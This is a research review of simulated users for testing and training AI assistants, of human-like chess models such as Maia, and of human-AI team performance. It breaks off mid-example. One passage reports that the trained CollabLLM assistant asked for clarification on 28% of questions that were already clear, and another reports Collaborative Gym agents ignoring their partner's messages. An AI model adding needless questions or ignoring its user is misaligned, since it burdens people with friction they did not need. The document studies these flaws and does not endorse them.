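Most simulated users are ordinary language models given a long instruction called a persona prompt. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play the user and gave it a document that the user would be happy with, which they hid from the assistant. They prompted the model to put in little effort, start with vague requests, make occasional spelling mistakes and avoid copying from the document. Before each message, the model noted what the assistant had produced and what was still missing. It ended the conversation when it judged the result satisfactory or decided that the assistant could not help further.

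The alternative is a kind of behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from real conversations to predict what the *user* typed next. The model could pick up habits that nobody would think to put in a prompt.

Either way, the conversation produces an output, such as a piece of code or a changed booking, that a program or another language model can score. Developers can report the score as a test result or use it as a reward in training.

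### CollabLLM

Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of single replies. An immediate answer tends to look more helpful than a question, because the rater never sees what the question would have led to. Wu and colleagues instead scored each reply by the conversations that followed it:

1. The assistant proposes several replies at some point in a conversation.
2. For each reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times.
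3. The average score of these conversations becomes the reward for the reply.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to give replies with high rewards.

In symbols, the reward for a reply m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)]

where f stands for the possible continuations. The score R of a whole conversation is

R = success at the task − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

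Length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user reads and writes, and λ sets its weight in the reward. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A question can therefore receive a high reward even if it solves nothing by itself.

In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user also wanted to remove common words such as "the", and its final code was wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its code passed every test. A reward based only on how helpful the first reply looked would have favoured the wrong assumption.

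Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and compared it with the original model and with the original model when prompted to ask questions. These are the results with simulated users on a document-writing task:

| Assistant | Similarity to the goal document (%) | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
| Original model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
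| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |

In the CollabLLM study, 201 people recruited online then wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant said it made them think of things they had never thought of, though another complained of having to repeat information. This is good evidence that practice with simulated users can produce an assistant that real people prefer.

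CollabLLM also asked for clarification when it wasn't needed. On questions about short stories, a CollabLLM model trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared workspace where an agent can work with either a real or a simulated user. The tasks are planning a trip, writing a paper's related-work section, and analysing tables of data. Both partners can edit the work or send messages at any time. GPT-4o simulates the user and has information that the agent lacks, such as the budget for the trip. Whenever something changes, it chooses to answer a question, give feedback, do some of the work itself, wait or finish.

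The table compares an agent working alone with one that first decides whether to act, send a message or wait for its partner. Both ran on GPT-4o. The quality scores, from 0 to 1, cover only finished work.

| Task | Finished: alone | Finished: with simulated user | Quality: alone | Quality: with simulated user | Real users who preferred the joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 87.3% | 73.5% | 0.591 | 0.667 | 86% |
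| Related work | 96.0% | 97.0% | 0.583 | 0.658 | 66% |
| Tables | 99.1% | 89.1% | 0.408 | 0.434 | 74% |

The simulation correctly predicted that working together improves the result, but it underestimated how often the work gets finished. Simulated pairs had only 30 steps, and often ran out because the agent ignored messages or repeated itself. When 99 real people worked with the agent in 150 sessions, the work was finished every time because the people made sure of it.

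The agents' faults were fairly similar with real and simulated people. Communication failed in some way in 65% of real sessions and 80% of simulated ones, and the frequencies of specific errors had a rank correlation of 0.80 between the two settings. However, agents misjudged the limits of their tools or workspace in 28% of real sessions and only 13% of simulated ones.

Shao and colleagues also checked whether their simulated users seemed human. Raters found the behaviour plausible in 90% of sessions. Raters also compared real and simulated sessions side by side, and when they were willing to say which was simulated, they were right 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Simulated users that seemed human could still leave jobs unfinished that people would have completed.

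In another test, with 20 professionals for each of two tasks, participants tried the workspace with and without a rule that they and the agent take turns. In both tasks, 70% preferred to work without the rule. A simulation in which messages always alternate could not have revealed this preference.

### Where simulated users differ from real ones

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, with real people. The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 airline and shopping tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Most general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent look better than it was.

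The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. Here are some of the differences for GPT-4o:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Signs of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, then a username when that failed, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, explained itself in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person kept typing "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested adding bags to that booking anyway.

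The real gap may be even larger. The participants were playing a role, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed an automatic quality check, which probably removed some of the more careless customers.

Better prompting did not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its overall score for human likeness, which combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. A more direct way to limit a simulated user's patience is to build the limit into the simulation. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a later experiment in Collaborative Gym in which the simulated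 user rated each of the agent's actions and left when its patience ran out.

Training models specifically to simulate users or behave like people did not help either, at least in the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested. These models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for overall likeness, while Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of about the same size, scored 69.5. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. None of the four was trained on the conversations collected for this study, and training on similar conversations might work better.

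Simulated users also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by more than half the length of the scale. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score could not replace people's opinions either. People considered 70.6% of the failing conversations successful, and a third of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent running on GPT-4o with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It used 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with American participants was 45.2%, but the two averages were close only because large errors cancelled each other out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8%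 of the time with Americans, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points.

Part of this gap is probably chance. The researchers rated each task's difficulty from only five simulated conversations, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will show no successes in five conversations about a third of the time. Such a task would then look easier in any new test, with or without real people.

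The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss, and testing with a single simulated customer does not reveal them. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

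Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame for 49% of the failures with simulated users but 24% of those with people, who more often made the mistake themselves. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy and miss that it needed to get better at helping confused customers.

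### Personality and transparency

A simulation can also mislead developers about *why* conversations go well or badly. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, then had 290 people take the user's part (*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, ACL 2026). In two scenarios, the user negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something, such as a product being unsuitable. They varied the simulated users' extraversion and agreeableness, and five features of the AI, including transparency, which meant that the user could sometimes see the AI's reasoning.

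In the simulated job negotiations, personality had the strongest effects. For example, agreeable candidates got worse deals. The AI's features had little effect in these negotiations, though transparency mattered more in the simulations where the AI had something to hide. With real people, the AI's features, especially transparency, mattered most in all five scenarios, and personality mattered much less.

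Transparency lowered negotiation scores when one side's gain was the other's loss, but raised them when the two sides had more room to compromise. In both cases, people felt less successful and considered the AI less truthful, perhaps because they could see it working against them. In the sales scenario, transparency lowered an automatic judge's rating of the AI's truthfulness in simulation but raised it in conversations with people, even though those people found the transparent AI less truthful.

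The study with people had little chance of detecting an effect of agreeableness, because only 25 of the 290 participants were disagreeable, compared with half the simulated users. But extraversion was more evenly spread, and its effects were also weaker with people than in simulation. Cohen and colleagues used models from a single family and did not test individual effects for statistical significance. Still, a company that relied on the simulated negotiations would probably have adapted its agent to different personalities and paid little attention to whether users should see its reasoning.

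### Practice partners

Some simulated people serve as practice partners for real people. A practice partner has to be believable, and difficult in the ways the learner needs to handle, but it does not have to match the average person or anyone in particular. Language models tend to be polite and cooperative, which makes it harder for them to play difficult people.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Couple Conflict*, built a simulated couple for training couples therapists. The couple shows a common pattern in which one partner, Alex, criticises and makes demands while the other, Jordan, withdraws. Both run on GPT-4o-mini and communicate in speech and text.

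The researchers interviewed two experienced therapists and studied transcripts of seven real sessions. They identified six stages of a session: greeting, raising a problem, escalation, de-escalation, speaking directly to each other about feelings, and wrapping up. After each message from the therapist, a controller determines which stage the session has reached and gives Alex and Jordan new instructions. During escalation, Alex and Jordan can argue for up to five turns unless the therapist interrupts.

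The researchers compared this system with a version that gave each agent only its name, the scenario, and the fact that it was part of a couple in therapy. Twenty-one licensed therapists spent 15 minutes with each version, without knowing which was which. A language model checked the couple's replies, and the therapists rated both versions.

| Measure | Full system | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
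| Replies that fit the demanding or withdrawing role | 70.7% | 4.9% |
| Replies that fit the stage | 83.8% | 63.8% |
| Replies consistent with earlier ones | 87.9% | 93.7% |
| Realism, out of 5 | 4.16 | 2.71 |
| Expected value for novices, out of 5 | 3.95 | 2.62 |

People who independently labelled the stages agreed with the controller 83% of the time. One therapist wrote that the couple "started fighting, just as they do at home". The full system contradicted itself slightly more often, probably because it had more instructions to follow.

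The simple version was a weak baseline, so the study does not show that a controller is better than a detailed prompt. It also included no trainees. The therapists only judged how useful the system would be for novices, and nobody has yet shown that practising with Alex and Jordan makes anyone a better therapist.

In a pilot study, the couple sometimes argued for so long that therapists never reached the later stages, so the researchers made the controller move on to de-escalation after a therapist had tried twice to calm things down. This lets learners practise the whole session, but it could also teach them that two attempts are usually enough.

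### Is it enough to rank agents correctly?

One defence of simulated users is that they only need to rank agents correctly. If a simulator adds 14 points to every agent's score, a developer choosing between two agents will still pick the better one, even if the simulated users are unconvincing.

Zhou and colleagues' results give some support for this. GPT-4o wrote very unlike a real customer, but it still led to roughly the right outcomes. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people.

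The argument fails when agents differ in how well they handle something that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time if the customer volunteers an order number and 30% otherwise, while agent B always asks for the number and succeeds 75% of the time. If 90% of simulated customers volunteer it, A scores 84% and looks better than B. If only half of real customers do, A scores 60% and is worse than B.

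The two 2026 studies of τ-bench cannot show whether this happens in practice, because each tested only one agent with people. But Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the customer simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%. Scores from tests with different simulators are therefore hard to compare.

CollabLLM and Collaborative Gym offer a little more evidence. CollabLLM performed best with both simulated and real users, but the efficiency ranking of the two versions of the original model seems to have reversed. The version prompted to ask questions used 12% fewer tokens than the other with simulated users, but the reported time savings imply that real people spent about 6% longer with it. One person complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Tokens and time are different measures, but developers count tokens partly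 because they hope to save people time.

In Collaborative Gym, which agent ranks higher depends on how the developer scores unfinished work. If it counts as zero, the agent working alone scores 0.873 × 0.591 = 0.516 on trip planning, and the agent working with a simulated user scores 0.735 × 0.667 = 0.490. The agent working alone also scores higher on data tables, by 0.404 to 0.387. Real users preferred the joint result on both tasks, so a developer who used this reasonable score would have picked the wrong agent on two of the three tasks.

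Even with a correct ranking, a company would not know whether its best agent is good enough to release, or whether that agent serves some customers much worse than others. Training with simulated users is riskier than testing with them, because training keeps pushing the assistant toward whatever the simulator rewards. If simulated users never get annoyed, only the penalty for length discourages the assistant from asking too many questions.

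In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest using simulated people for quick screening and early development, and real participants for systems that are close to release. They expect current simulations to underrepresent tiredness, emotion and the variety of real users. To check benchmarks at lower cost, Zhou and colleagues propose that developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then have real people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

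## Do people learn more from an agent that plays or reasons like a person?

It may be a while before anyone knows whether practice with a simulated couple improves skill at couples therapy, because that skill is much harder to measure than skill at chess. Chess players' ratings go up when they win and down when they lose, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 75% of the time. Computers have been stronger than any person for about twenty years, and the website Lichess holds records of over a billion games between people of every level. Researchers can therefore build one agent that plays like a beginner and another that plays far better than any human, and test which one helps people improve.

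### How Maia learned to play like people

Maia, the chess program introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), was built to predict the move a person would play, whereas chess engines are normally designed to find the move most likely to win. Maia is a set of nine behaviour clones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate neural network on 12 million games from each band. Each network learned to predict the next move from the current position and the last six moves by each side.

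They borrowed most of Maia's design from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, but left out its search, which explores what might happen after each promising move before the program chooses one. Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability. Adding a little search made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, presumably because search finds good moves that people overlook.

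The researchers tested Maia on about 500,000 positions from each rating band. They excluded opening moves, which people often play from memory, and moves by players nearly out of time. Maia matched 46% to 52.9% of human moves, depending on the version and the players. Each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, matched only 33% to 41% of players' moves, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched 46% at best. Websites weaken Stockfish for beginners by limiting how far ahead it looks. This lets beginners win, so the engine can be human-level for them, but it isn't human-like because it doesn't err as they do. An engine that looks three moves ahead will never overlook a bishop it could take at once, as a beginner might, yet it misses everything that happens on the fourth move. Every version of Stockfish predicted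 strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors of almost everybody, including players they would easily beat.

### Maia-2 and models of individual players

Maia's nine networks were trained separately, so together they give an erratic picture of how people improve. They might predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 find the right move but players rated 1400 blunder. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, and trained it on 169 million games. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for Maia.

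Maia-2 matched 53.25% of human moves, compared with 51.39% for the best single version of Maia. But Maia has nine versions, and using the best one tested for each of three skill groups would raise its average to 52.4%, which narrows the gap to less than a percentage point.

Later models have improved further. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with the earlier models on games from 2022.

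| Model | Accuracy in the Maia-2 study | Accuracy in the Maia-3 study |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best version | 40.43% | not tested |
| Leela, best version | 44.53% | not tested |
| Maia | 51.39% (best single version) | 51.6% (version nearest the player's rating) |
| Maia-2 | 53.25% | 52.0% |
| Allie | not tested | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | not tested | 57.1% |

The second comparison puts Maia-2 at a slight disadvantage, because it was trained on slower games than those in the test and, unlike Allie and Maia-3, receives no information about earlier moves. No model could get close to 100%, because people's moves, like their survey answers, are not fully consistent.

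All these models predict a typical player of a given strength. To model a particular person, researchers first tried training Maia further on that person's games. According to *Matilda* (2026), this raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points for people with at least 5,000 games, but did not work for people with about 1,000. Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

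Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needed only 20 games. Their system, Maia4All, first learns the styles of a varied set of people who have played many games. It then finds the one a new player most resembles and adjusts from there. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, a smaller gain than *Matilda* reports for the older method, but with a tiny fraction of the data. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that this kind of accuracy ignores the natural variability of human play. For example, a coach would want to know that a student plays a certain bad move one time in three, even though it is never the most likely move.

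### Can such a model find a learner's mistakes?

There is fairly good evidence that human-like models can anticipate mistakes. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts the exact move a person plays more than 25% of the time, even when the move is a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen. The post suggests that Maia could go through a player's games and separate predictable blunders from random ones. A player can work on a predictable mistake that they keep making, while a random one may only mean that they were tired.

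Warning someone *before* they blunder is harder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network for this, defining a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Using information that included the position, the players' ratings and the time left, the network was right 71.7% of the time on a test in which half the moves were blunders. Most moves in real games are not blunders. If one in ten were, and the network were equally accurate on both kinds of move, only about 22% of its warnings would be correct.

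Maia-2 adds a way to judge which mistakes a player is ready to stop making. In about 22% of positions, it predicts a poor move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. A coach could look for mistakes that players slightly stronger than the student no longer make. However, the model learned this from different people at each rating rather than from the same people as they improved. Players now at 1500 may have started younger or studied more than those at 1100, so the 1100 players may not improve in the same order.

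*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) followed 3,000 Lichess players who had played against bots. Those who used an AI to analyse their losses to bots went on to play more accurately against people, while analysing their wins made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people learn from feedback on their mistakes, but players chose which games to analyse, and keener players may both study their losses and improve faster. Lichess's analysis comes from Stockfish, so the feedback that seemed to help was not human-like.

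### Does playing with a human-like agent teach more?

Maia's developers call it "ideal for training, game analysis, and even coaching" on their website, Maia Chess. The argument is that people can learn more easily from realistic decisions than from perfect ones. This is sensible, but no published trial seems to have tested it. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to practise with Maia or with a weakened Stockfish, then compare how well the two groups play against human opponents some months later.

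In a randomised experiment on Lichess, Tang and colleagues assigned people who challenged their bots to play either Maia or Maia-2. People asked for a rematch 40.3% of the time with Maia and 41.2% with Maia-2, so they apparently enjoyed both about equally. The experiment did not measure whether anyone improved, and it had no ordinary engine for comparison. The researchers left teaching tools for later work and say that Maia-2 cannot currently replace a skilled human coach.

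The nearest evidence comes from early chess computers, which went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference to compare how about 20,000 tournament players in the two regions progressed between 1970 and 2000. Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points, which made a player about 3% more likely to beat someone who had previously been their equal. This probably underestimates the effect of practising with a computer, because the comparison includes everyone in a region, whether or not they used one.

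The benefit was greater for people who had few tournaments nearby, which suggests that the computers substituted for human partners. But when an opponent blundered, players with access to computers were less likely to take advantage and win than players without. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that this is because computers don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who practise with them get less experience of punishing careless mistakes. They suggest that a computer might train people better if it sometimes blundered as a person does.

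This is the best argument for practising with something like Maia, though it is indirect. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, so they may just have had less practice against people. Even if the explanation is right, it applies to only one skill. A partner that makes a beginner's mistakes would be good practice for beating beginners, but it would rarely show anyone a better move than the ones they already know.

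### What professionals learned from unfamiliar play

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, at the board game Go. Other superhuman programs followed within a year or so, and they played in ways that surprised professionals. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined what happened to human play. They took 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game, and had another superhuman program, KataGo, estimate how good each one was:

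decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

The quality of human Go players' moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory. Afterwards it rose by 0.60 percentage points per move. That gain is small for one move, but it adds up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves in a game.

The researchers also identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, this move came sooner and was better. Such moves had previously been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average. Their quality then rose by 0.52 points more than that of other moves, which cut the difference to about 0.09 points.

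Perhaps the professionals had just memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before.
- Players also made better replies when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no use.

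So memorisation can't be the whole explanation, but it is harder to say what the professionals learned, or how. The study compares play before and after 2016 and has no group of players without access to the programs. Professionals could also use the programs to check their own ideas, so some of the improvement may have come from better feedback rather than from the programs' unfamiliar style. Still, it is hard to think of another cause of the improvement that would have appeared in the same year.

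Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach unfamiliar ideas deliberately. They looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans in its games. They kept only the patterns that carried information missing from human games and that a second AI program could learn to use. They then collected positions illustrating each idea and gave them to four chess grandmasters as puzzles.

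In the study, the grandmasters first solved some puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, along with the lines of play it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

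Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, so the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. There was also no control group, so the gains might have come from easier puzzles in the final phase, or from the grandmasters getting used to the kind of answer the researchers wanted.

The individual results are more persuasive than the totals. In four puzzles about one idea, one grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans at first and two out of four afterwards. Those plans broke the usual rules of good play, for example by advancing the pawns in front of one's own king, and the grandmaster called one "not natural". Other ideas did not transfer. In the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played something more familiar.

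AlphaZero learned without any human games, so these ideas did not come from imitating people. Schut and colleagues taught them in a much more conventional way, with puzzles grouped by theme, which chess students often use. They also discarded ideas that another program could not learn. An agent can evidently have something to teach *because* it doesn't play like a person, if someone finds a way for people to learn it.

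### When the agent is the learner

An agent that learns from a person has the same difficulty in reverse. Someone might show a household robot a glass jar and a plastic bottle to teach it to sort rubbish by material. If the robot judges similarity by shape, it will put the next glass bottle in with the plastic, even though both examples were correct. A robot that already grouped objects by material would need only those two examples.

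*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with an experiment. A teacher and a student each have a grid of items from several categories, and nearby items tend to share a category. The teacher, who knows the categories, reveals one example of each, and the student labels the rest. The researchers varied how similarly the two represented the items by rearranging the student's grid so that items close together for the teacher were far apart for the student. They separately varied how much the teacher knew by giving the teacher some wrong labels.

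They first ran simulations in which the student was a simple program that gave each item the label of the nearest example. At a given error rate, students did better when their grid was more like the teacher's, unless the teacher made so many errors that a closer match no longer helped. They then had machine teachers choose examples for 480 people, with similar results. Students did about as well with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 (1 means identical grids) as with one that mislabelled 40% of the items but had an alignment of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when the categories ran in columns, which people did not seem to expect.

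None of these experiments had a person teaching an agent. The results with simulated students suggest that an agent would be easier to teach if it represented the world as its teacher does, but the teachers were programs too. A human teacher who saw the glass bottle go in the wrong bin would probably correct the mistake. But the experiment allowed only one round of examples, and the simulated students could not change how they represented the items, so the results may overstate how much a mismatch matters in a long partnership.

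A teacher can also close the gap by working out how the student sees the items and choosing examples accordingly. In the simulations, a teacher that did this for one student taught as well as a perfectly aligned one. The advantage fell quickly as the class grew, because the same examples had to suit students who saw the items differently. A teaching agent that works with one person therefore needs a good model of how that person thinks, but does not have to think that way itself.

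### How far ahead can a useful partner be?

A practice partner probably has to be better than the learner. Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess computers mainly helped people who were weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. Early machines played like amateurs at best, so stronger players didn't benefit much until better machines came out.

It is less clear whether a partner can be too strong. An engine rates a move on the assumption that excellent moves will follow it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that such ratings often have little practical value for people, who would have to find a precise sequence of further moves to benefit. An experiment from April 2026, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, gives this some support. Twenty people played 600 games with advice from Stockfish, advice from a method designed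 to help human players, or no advice. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often with the second method's advice than with Stockfish's. The difference in win rate was over 35% for the weakest players and disappeared for the strongest. However, players received the advice during the games, and people can do better with help without learning anything, or even lose skill by relying on it.

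Schut and colleagues expected AlphaZero's ideas to fall within grandmasters' zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. A beginner shown the same puzzles would probably have learned nothing, because a beginner cannot follow the lines of play that justify each move. Learning seems to depend on the size of the step the learner has to take, and a very strong partner can still offer small steps if it knows which ones the learner can manage.

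A chess tutor could combine a strong engine, which finds the best move, with a model like Maia-2, which can estimate the rating at which people start to play it. For someone rated 1300, a move that most players find by 1500 is probably a better next lesson than one that only Stockfish would find. Nobody seems to have tested whether people taught this way improve faster, or whether 200 points is the right gap between the learner's rating and the move's. Lichess would be a good place to test this, since researchers have already randomly assigned its players to different bots and would only need to follow their ratings for a few months.

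## When is a partner that differs from people more useful?

Two doctors who trained at the same hospital may overlook the same faint shadow on an X-ray, and then a second opinion doesn't help. An agent that learned to read X-rays differently might spot the shadow, though it might also miss something both doctors would see. Complementarity is the benefit a human-AI team gets from having members with different strengths who make different mistakes.

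If a doctor and an agent each misread 20% of X-rays and their errors are independent, both will misread 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). A team that picked the correct answer whenever either had it would then be right 96% of the time. If both misread exactly the same X-rays, the team cannot do better than 80%, so a perfect copy of the doctor would not improve the team's accuracy as a second reader.

To reach 96%, though, someone must know whom to trust. With independent errors, both are right about 64% of the X-rays and only one is right about 32%. If the team backs the right member in a share k of those cases, its accuracy is

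0.64 + 0.32k

Choosing by the toss of a coin (k = 0.5) gives 80%, which is no better than either member alone.

A larger group can pool its answers instead of choosing one member to believe. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which people and AI systems assessed more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. A doctor working with a single agent has no majority to rely on when the two disagree.

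### What experiments on human-AI teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI than today's language models. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The researchers measured effect sizes with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

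Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever member was better alone:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

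The comparison is slightly biased against teams because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. This bias is unlikely to explain the large difference between the second and third rows.

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to follow it. They cite an earlier study that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

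| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the errors were independent, choosing the right answer whenever either member had it would have given 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so both teams could have improved a lot. But just to match the AI on the reviews, people would have had to choose the right answer in 69% of the cases where only one member was right. This would have been difficult, because they were barely better than chance at recognising fake reviews themselves. With the birds, 61% would have been enough to match the better member, and people knew more about the subject.

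Dividing the work in advance can avoid this problem, because nobody has to choose between two complete answers. Only three of the 106 experiments did this. Their teams beat the better member by 0.22 on average, but with so few results this could easily be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think a natural division of labour may also explain why creative tasks went better, since a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI.

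Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a second analysis in October, limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra searched for studies and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

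In this analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies also differed in other ways. Their checks on the agents' work were also small. A separate agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but agreed with only 83% of the decisions about which papers to include.

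If AI systems keep improving, there will be more tasks that AI does better than a person and where giving the person the final say tends to make the result worse. There may still be legal, ethical or safety reasons to keep a person involved. Both analyses leave out jobs that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where a team might be most valuable.

### Why the most accurate agent may not help most

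Even when people know whom to trust, an agent can be accurate on the wrong cases. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, point out that the best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. In their model, a person can accept an agent's recommendation at no cost or solve the case themselves, which costs λ in time and effort. A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake loses β points. If the person solves cases correctly with probability a, they should accept the recommendation when the agent's confidence is at least

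c = a − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who never makes mistakes, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below that, the person does the work and earns half a point. Here is how two imaginary agents would do on 100 cases:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where it is confident, all correct | 40 | 60 |
| Cases where it is unsure | 60, of which 42 correct | 40, of which 20 correct |
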